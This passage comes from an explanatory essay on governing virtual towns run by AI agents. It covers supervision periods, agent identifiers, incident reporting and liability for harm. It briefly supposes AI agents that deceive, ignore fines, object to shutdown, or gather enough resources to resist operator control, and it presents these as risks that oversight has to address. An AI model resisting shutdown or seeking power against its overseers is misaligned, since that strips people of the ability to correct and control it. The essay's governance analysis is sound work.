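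This would take very little of the operator's time. Across all five towns, residents added two tools and created no new members. Even the Claude town, which passed nearly everything, voted on only 58 proposals in 15 days, about four a day. Residents would lose some self-government, as LambdaMOO's players did when the wizards took back a veto. The reviewer needs to see the full effects of each proposal, because a ballot that hides them could mislead a person as easily as it misled the agents in Rehm's fishery.

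### How long to stay away

An operator should not leave a world unattended for longer than it has already run under supervision with the same model, rules and tools. For a town like those in Emergence World, that means at most 15 days. When the model changes, the operator should start again with a shorter period.

One successful run is still weak evidence. A world that fails in 45% of 15-day runs will get through five in a row about 5% of the time, so five successful runs can't rule out a failure rate that high. It takes 59 successful runs in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%.

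The main objection is that rare failures may take longer to appear than any practical test can run. If a failure happens on average once a year, a 15-day test has only a 4% chance of showing it. Running many copies side by side helps when the failure is equally likely on any day, but only a long run can reveal failures that need something to build up first, such as inflation, crowded memories or the slow concentration of wealth.

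The objection is correct. Keeping unattended runs no longer than supervised ones can't guarantee safety. But that is a reason to supervise the world for longer before leaving it, rather than to drop the limit. An operator can run the world for a month with daily human checks, then leave it alone for a week and keep extending the supervised run. An alarm and a recent saved state also limit the damage from failures that didn't appear in testing.

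### Naming agents and reporting them

After an incident, investigators need to know which agent was responsible. The model's name isn't enough to identify it, because Flora and Mira both ran on Gemini in the mixed town, and thousands of other agents may use the same model. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for individual instances, such as a single chat session. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that an identifier could link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and the company that deployed it.

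*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds *identity binding*, which links an agent to a person or company that can be held responsible for it. Like a car's number plate, the identifier doesn't have to show the public the owner's name. A trusted organisation could hold the name and reveal it only to those who need it, such as a court. An identifier can also follow a task that an agent splits among helpers, so an owner can't escape blame by giving each helper one harmless-looking part.

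Binding reduces privacy. Thieves can steal identifiers, and a leaked record of what an agent does could help criminals find valuable targets. Chan and colleagues conclude that binding may not be appropriate everywhere. The case for it is strongest where an agent can spend money or contact strangers.

Chan and colleagues also want agents and people to have somewhere to report incidents. A company may never see the harm its agent does to another company's agent, but reports from those affected can reveal it. Reporting has to be easy, since few agents in the rebuilt town walked to the police station.

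Easy reporting also invites false reports, and agents can write convincing ones. The people or software receiving reports have to filter these out and act on the rest. Companies may hide incidents that damage their reputation, so Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting, as in aviation. They expect that holding companies to account will also require governments.

### Who answers for the harm?

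If an agent in a virtual marketplace sells a stranger concert tickets that don't exist, the stranger can't sue the agent because, as Chan and colleagues note, AI agents are not legal entities. Courts, contracts and regulation apply to the people and organisations behind the agent. These could include the user who told it to make money, the company that deployed it, the operator that gave it access to payments and the developer of the model. Who pays will depend on the country, their contracts, and what each of them did and could have foreseen. Identity binding could help by showing who the agent was selling for.

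Responsibility is harder to assign when several agents cause harm together. Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a group of agents like a company, which the law can hold liable as a single body without working out each employee's share. This could suit a team of agents working for one business. It fits rival sellers that match each other's prices much less well, because they have different owners and never formed a group. Tomašev and colleagues also propose insurance, with higher premiums for riskier agents, so that victims can get compensation while experts are still arguing about the cause.

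Hyland-Wood and colleagues' proposal of November 2026 leaves responsibility with the organisations that run agents and focuses on evidence. Their shared record prevents a dishonest company from deleting evidence of its agents' actions before a court sees it. In the ticket case, the record could prove that the agent listed the tickets and took the money, but not that the owner knew the tickets were fake.

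A more radical idea is to let agents own property and make contracts in their own name, as companies already do. Legal scholars Salib and Goldstein, whom Chan and colleagues cite, argue that sufficiently capable future agents should have legal rights. One practical argument is that an agent with its own money could compensate its victims even if its owner had disappeared. Agents could also deal with each other without finding a person to take responsibility for every bargain, and an agent with something to lose might have more reason to keep its word.

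One argument against letting victims sue only the agent is that the agent may be unable to pay. If an agent owns $100 and causes a loss of $10,000, the victim still loses $9,900. An owner could exploit this by running a hundred agents that hold little money and moving their profits elsewhere. Companies can also hide money, but they have directors and owners whom courts can pursue. Fines also may not change an agent's behaviour, as Anchor showed.

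Property rights would also make supervision harder. If Flora legally owned its credits, an operator that restored the world to yesterday's state might be taking Flora's property. An agent with a right to fulfill its contracts could object to a shutdown that stopped it. And a group of agents that could own computers and keep its profits might become powerful enough to resist control. Tomašev and colleagues want operators to watch for this danger even when agents have no legal ownership.

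Today's virtual worlds can get most of the practical benefits without giving agents new rights. The engine can let an agent hold credits, pay a deposit and make contracts that the engine enforces, while a named person or company remains the legal owner. If the agent causes harm, the victim gets some money quickly from the deposit, and the owner is liable for the rest.
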